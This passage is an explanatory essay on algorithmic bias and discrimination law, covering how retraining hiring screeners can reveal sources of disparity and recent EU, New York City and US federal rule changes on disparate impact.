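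The objection to imposed values is strongest when someone chooses the proportions they want and adjusts the data to match. It is much weaker when independent evidence shows that the records are wrong, as laboratory tests did for the health costs. For example, a bank that discovers its clerks treated women's late payments more harshly than men's can correct the entries without a theory of justice.

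Historical bias is harder to deal with because there is no error to correct. If low wages really make women less likely to repay, lending according to the accurate records passes the effect of those wages on to women who want loans, while lending at equal rates passes it on to the bank or its other customers. Either policy favours somebody, but Kleinberg and colleagues think algorithms at least help by quantifying the trade-off. For example, if minority applicants had attended worse schools, a college could see how much admitting more of them would lower average first-year grades, and would then have to say how large a drop it considers acceptable.

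### Can algorithms make discrimination easier to prove?

Kleinberg and colleagues also argue that discrimination should be easier to prove when an algorithm is involved than when people decide alone. A manager accused of discrimination may lie, or may not know why one applicant seemed better than another. The manager also can't judge the same applicant afresh as someone of the other sex, whereas an investigator can alter an application and have an algorithm score it again as often as needed. The St George's administrator ran such a test when Collier asked for one.

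"Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms" distinguishes two programs that people often confuse. The "screener" gives each applicant a score, and the "trainer" builds the screener from past data. Testing the screener shows how it treats applicants. Records of the training show which outcome the developers chose to predict, which features they allowed and whose examples they used. An investigator can then work out how much of a gap between groups comes from each of these choices and how much comes from causes outside the firm, such as unequal schools.

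Suppose a company trains a screener to predict sales revenue, and the screener recommends 50 percent of men and 30 percent of women. The company has usually given men the richer sales territories. When an investigator retrains the screener on revenue adjusted for territory, it recommends 50 percent of men and 45 percent of women. Using unadjusted revenue as the label therefore accounts for 15 points of the original 20-point gap, a figure the investigator could not get by questioning a sales manager.

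This requires a lot of access. Kleinberg and colleagues would require firms to store every component of an algorithm, including the training data, and let others examine and experiment with them. They warn that without such rules, discrimination could become even harder to detect. An investigator would also need to know which group each applicant belongs to, and would need both the trainer and the screener, because only retraining can show what different records would have produced.

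Experience so far supports the warning more than the hope. Even with unusual access to pymetrics's records, Bommasani and colleagues could not say what caused the disparities they found. That access ended in December 2025, and they call on governments to create new ways for independent researchers to study hiring software.

The argument also covers only one kind of system, a screener trained on a known table of data to predict a chosen outcome. Its authors say other kinds need separate analysis. An employer that asks a general-purpose chatbot to rank résumés has no training table to share, and the chatbot's developer may be unwilling to share its own.

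Kleinberg and colleagues believe that well-regulated algorithms could reduce discrimination, though they do not think algorithms are objective. They cite a study of decisions in New York about whom to jail before trial. Using an algorithm to rank defendants' risks more accurately could in principle have reduced the number of people jailed by 42 percent without increasing crime. Black and Hispanic people, who made up nine in ten of those in jail, would have gained most. The 42 percent figure is calculated from past cases, so it does not show what judges would do with the algorithm's advice.

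### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, which include most software for screening job applicants, to examine their training data for biases likely to cause illegal discrimination. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them that year. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the data-governance duties themselves have not changed.

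The delay is partly due to unfinished technical standards, which would tell developers how to comply. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real".

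Ceccon and colleagues criticize the law for leaving "completely undefined" how developers should look for bias in practice. They also note that legislation and standards emphasize how groups are represented in the data, so a developer could work hard to balance the groups but leave errors in the labels that do more harm.

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs in the city unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and a summary of the results is public. The auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity but need not examine the training data. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a tool with a ratio of 0.5 can comply. As the figures for pymetrics showed, an audit that combines many positions can also miss disparities at particular ones.

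American federal policy has moved away from testing results. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The order directed agencies to give such cases low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

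The Office of Legal Counsel followed on 9 June 2026 with an opinion for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which calls the commission's hiring guidelines unconstitutional. A disparate-impact case has three steps. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparity, the employer shows that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business, and the worker can still win by pointing to an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity. The opinion keeps these steps but makes the employer's far easier. It presumes that selection procedures are related to the job, and employers would be liable only for irrational or arbitrary practices. The office also wants workers to prove the cause of a disparity from the start of a case and to give specific evidence that a better alternative exists.

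For a model trained on past decisions, that evidence would often have to come from the employer or its vendor, because a rejected applicant usually doesn't have the applications, the scores or the means to train new models. Isley and colleagues needed all three to show that a rubric produced a better and more balanced class.

Crowell & Moring point out that the opinion lacks the force of law and that employers can still be liable. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) adds that the opinion does not end private lawsuits or claims under state law. An employer could therefore be sued for leaving a disparity alone and draw the federal government's disapproval for correcting it. Former agency leaders have called the opinion a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026).

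The EEOC has begun to act on the new policy. It rescinded two older guidance documents on 30 June, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the commission has sent a proposal to withdraw its hiring guidelines to the White House for review. On 8 December 2026 it voted 2–1 to stop requiring large companies to report the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers each year. Companies had filed these reports since 1966, and investigators had often used them to decide which employers to look at first. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026) quotes the dissenting commissioner, Kalpana Kotagal: "Erasing data won't erase discrimination. It will make it harder to prove." The chair, Andrea Lucas, says that some companies used the figures to favour women and minorities, and that the commission can still demand them in an investigation.
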